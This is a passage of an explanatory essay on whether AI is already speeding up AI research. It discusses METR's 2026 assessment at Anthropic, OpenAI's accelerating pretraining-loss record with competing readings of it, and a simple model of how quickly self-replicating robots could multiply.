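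The disagreement is partly about how much a researcher can learn from a small experiment. If a training run one-thousandth the size of a leading model's is just as informative, the same chips allow 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Better reasoning could help researchers learn more from small runs, and models can already choose experiments more efficiently than experts on some small tasks. But some improvements may show up only at full scale, and better reasoning can't replace the large runs needed to detect them.

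### Has the loop already begun?

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

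Outsiders can't check much of this. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the finding is right, it counts against the strictest view of the chip shortage. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra research labor could not have doubled the pace if a lack of computing power were already a severe limit, though he thinks it could still become one later. An elasticity near zero would be hard to reconcile with a twofold speed-up. But in the example above, an elasticity of 0.7 allows research effort to rise fivefold before it stalls, so we would expect to see a doubling even if computing power becomes a severe limit later.

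Reasoning training could also explain the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of forum posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were not yet good enough to explain the change. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, so it may have got the same boost later. Such a boost happens once, whereas a loop would keep adding speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

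In November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The usual formula gives each correct token a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it, and averages the penalties. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would score 0.99, and one that gave it 47% would score 0.76.

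GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that a model scoring about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks AI could conceivably bring a similar rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

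This could be the start of a self-improvement loop, or it could be a company catching up after a setback. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up. The company had reportedly failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of computing power to spare. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is driving the improvement, the fast pace should continue or increase in 2027.

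Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which the loss doesn't capture.

### Would reasoning AI soon build robots?

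If better reasoning led quickly to good robots, the lack of a body would be only a temporary limit. An AI that can do research could design cheaper robot hands, write better control software and plan the factories. Once robots could do the physical work in the economy, they could build more chips, laboratories and robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the result an industrial explosion, meaning a rapid and sustained increase in the rate at which industry expands.

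Forethought considers this loop the most likely of the three to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which makes r about 1 even without new ideas. If the robots also improve at all from one generation to the next, r is above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but in the past innovation has more than made up for shortages of materials.

This argument is about whether growth would accelerate, not about how fast it would be. The speed depends mainly on how much work it takes to make a robot. Suppose every robot spent all its time making others. Then

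doubling time = 0.69 × N / H

where H is the number of hours a robot works in a year and N is the number of robot-hours needed to make another one. N has to include a share of the work of mining the metal, making the parts, generating the power and building the factory. If H is 6,000 and N is also 6,000, the number of robots doubles about every eight months, and a million robots become a billion in about seven years. If N is 60,000, each doubling takes seven years and the same growth takes seven decades. If a tenth of the robots also wore out each year, their number would never grow at all.

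Better reasoning could reduce N a lot, since a good design might need fewer parts and simpler factories. It would also help robots learn new tasks. But engineers still have to run a new robot hand for months to find out when it breaks, and today's robots learn partly from records of physical movement that somebody has to collect. The first generations of robots would also have to come from factories that depend on human workers.

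Those workers could hold back the whole loop, because it runs at full speed only if robots can do every job in it. Suppose people still had to do 5% of the work, such as fitting soft cables or fixing unusual faults. A robot that took 6,000 hours to make would then need 300 hours of human labor. A million people, each working 2,000 hours a year, could supply enough labor for about 6.7 million robots a year, however many robots already existed. Production would stay at that level until robots learned the remaining jobs or more people did them. Robots are still worst at handling soft objects delicately, so these jobs could well be among the last that AI learns to do.
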